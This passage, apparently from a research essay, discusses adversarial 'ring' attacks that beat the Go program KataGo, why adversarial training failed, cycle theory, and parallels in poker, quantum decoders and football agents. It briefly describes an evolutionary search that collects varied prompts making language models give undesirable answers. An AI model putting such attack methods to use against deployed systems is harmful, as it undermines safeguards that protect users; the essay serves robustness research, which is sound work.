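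Large rings in danger are rare in both human games and self-play. Wu estimates that they appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so fewer than a thousand of a million human games would contain one. Training reduces the average squared error, which is at most 4 for a single result, so getting every one of those games right would lower the average by no more than 0.004. A network can lower the average more by judging ordinary positions a little better.

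Rarity alone doesn't explain why the defences failed. In the nine rounds of adversarial training, 18% of the victim's games were against an opponent that made rings, yet a new kind of ring still beat it. Each round mostly supplied one kind, so the victim saw many rings but few kinds. The remaining explanations are that the training data have never been varied enough, or that networks trained in the usual way learn a collection of separate cases where a person would learn one rule. Tseng and colleagues similarly leave open whether the problem comes from AlphaZero's style of training or from deep learning in general.

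An experiment could distinguish between these explanations, because ordinary code can generate boards with rings and count each group's liberties exactly. Researchers could train convolutional networks and transformers on millions of such boards, with rings as common as other groups and varied in size and contents, but leave out certain kinds of ring. If the networks counted correctly on the kinds they had never seen, a lack of variety would be the more likely cause, and self-play against a wide range of opponents might fix it. If they failed, the problem would be how such networks generalise. A full test would also need a fresh adversary against each program, since good scores on a fixed set of boards have not reliably predicted how a program performs under attack.

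### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

A different account starts from the results of games instead of the network. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) claims that cycles fade with skill, and pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the number of cycles, which is greatest among middling players.

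They proved that the wide part is enormous by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their construction, each player gets half of the board and can fill its points in about 180! different orders, enough to signal a 1,000-bit number identifying the player's strategy. Each player reads the other's number, looks up which strategy is supposed to win, and resigns if it is the other player's. Nobody would play like this in earnest, so the proof doesn't apply to strong players.

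Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments to support the narrowing at the top. They sampled roughly a thousand players per game from alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search, varying the search settings and random seeds, and found the expected shape in the real games they tested. They tested Go only on a 3×3 board. None of the sampled players had trained specifically to beat another, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal anything like the cyclic adversary.

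In the simplest version of the model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The attack on KataGo fits this version only if the layers are very broad. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so all three must share a layer, and a strategy's layer then indicates little about its skill. A looser version ranks groups of strategies against each other and allows individual exceptions, so the attack doesn't contradict it.

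Cycles could still fade as play gets closer to perfect. A perfect player can't lose to a weak one, and KataGo may be further from perfect than its rating against people suggests. The existence of a cycle doesn't explain why a network misjudges a ring, but it does support one of Czarnecki and colleagues' practical conclusions, that training against a varied population is safer than training against a single opponent.

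### From Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues conclude that better average performance doesn't automatically make a system reliable in the worst case. They had picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They also warn that an attacker could develop an attack on a public program and then use it on a private one, as the wins against other Go programs suggest. They give automated trading and self-driving vehicles as examples of where such failures could do real harm.

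Tseng and colleagues go further and argue that Go should be a favourable case for defenders, because the programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can only choose from a limited set of legal moves. Defending well also needn't conflict with playing well, though robustness and accuracy can conflict in image recognition. If robustness can't be achieved in Go, they expect it to be even harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks.

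Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, which would weaken this inference. A single misjudged group can lose an entire game, whereas many other tasks tolerate an occasional mistake. The adversary also needed a great many practice games, and the operator of an online service can cut off a suspicious user. But once the strategy was known, Pelrine beat the bot on KGS without the network's outputs or a long series of practice games, so restricting access only helps prevent people from finding a weakness.

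The essay on LessWrong discusses the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds that learn the same subject end up with the same concepts. Some AI safety researchers hope this is true, because it would make an AI's reasoning easier to understand. The essay's author had been certain that strong Go programs would learn what a living group is, and took the attack as evidence against the hypothesis. That evidence is stronger if KataGo's concept has many faults than if it is nearly right with one or two. The later attacks suggest many faults, though almost all of these attacks are variations on the ring.

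Later research found similar weaknesses in other systems, using different kinds of attacker. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested players trained by self-play with five learning methods, mostly on small forms of poker, against an adversary that could take away some of their legal actions. In a game with 50 states, choosing which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random, and in one with 5,531 states it did 4.8 times as much. Longer training didn't help the players recover. But a Go player can't forbid an opponent's moves, and these games are tiny, so the study is better evidence about self-play in general than about KataGo.

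A closer parallel comes from quantum computing. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer's memory. Training the network on these attacks cut their success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A new attacker trained against the improved network then found a different weak point. Because this network classifies errors rather than playing a game, the result gives some support to the view that the problem belongs to deep learning in general.

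A drawback of the method used on KataGo is that an adversary tends to stop at the first weakness that works. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for many weaknesses at once in TiZero, a strong program for simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas by ball position and, for each area, kept the situations in which TiZero did worst compared with a reference player. Samvelyan also used a related evolutionary search to collect varied prompts that make language models give undesirable answers, and reports that the method has helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. The victims in the nine rounds lacked a varied collection of this kind.

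It is harder to infer from Go whether more computation at run time would protect other systems. Wang and colleagues mention that language models can become more robust by working through alternatives before they answer, and compare this to KataGo's tree search, which helped without removing the weakness. The comparison is imperfect, because KataGo's search relies on the same network that misjudged the ring. A language model that listed a group's liberties one by one would be using a second method, which might not repeat the mistakes of its first answer. Extra computation should help most when it adds an independent check like this. In Go, a few lines of ordinary code can count liberties, but judging whether a ring with many liberties will survive still takes a search or a network.
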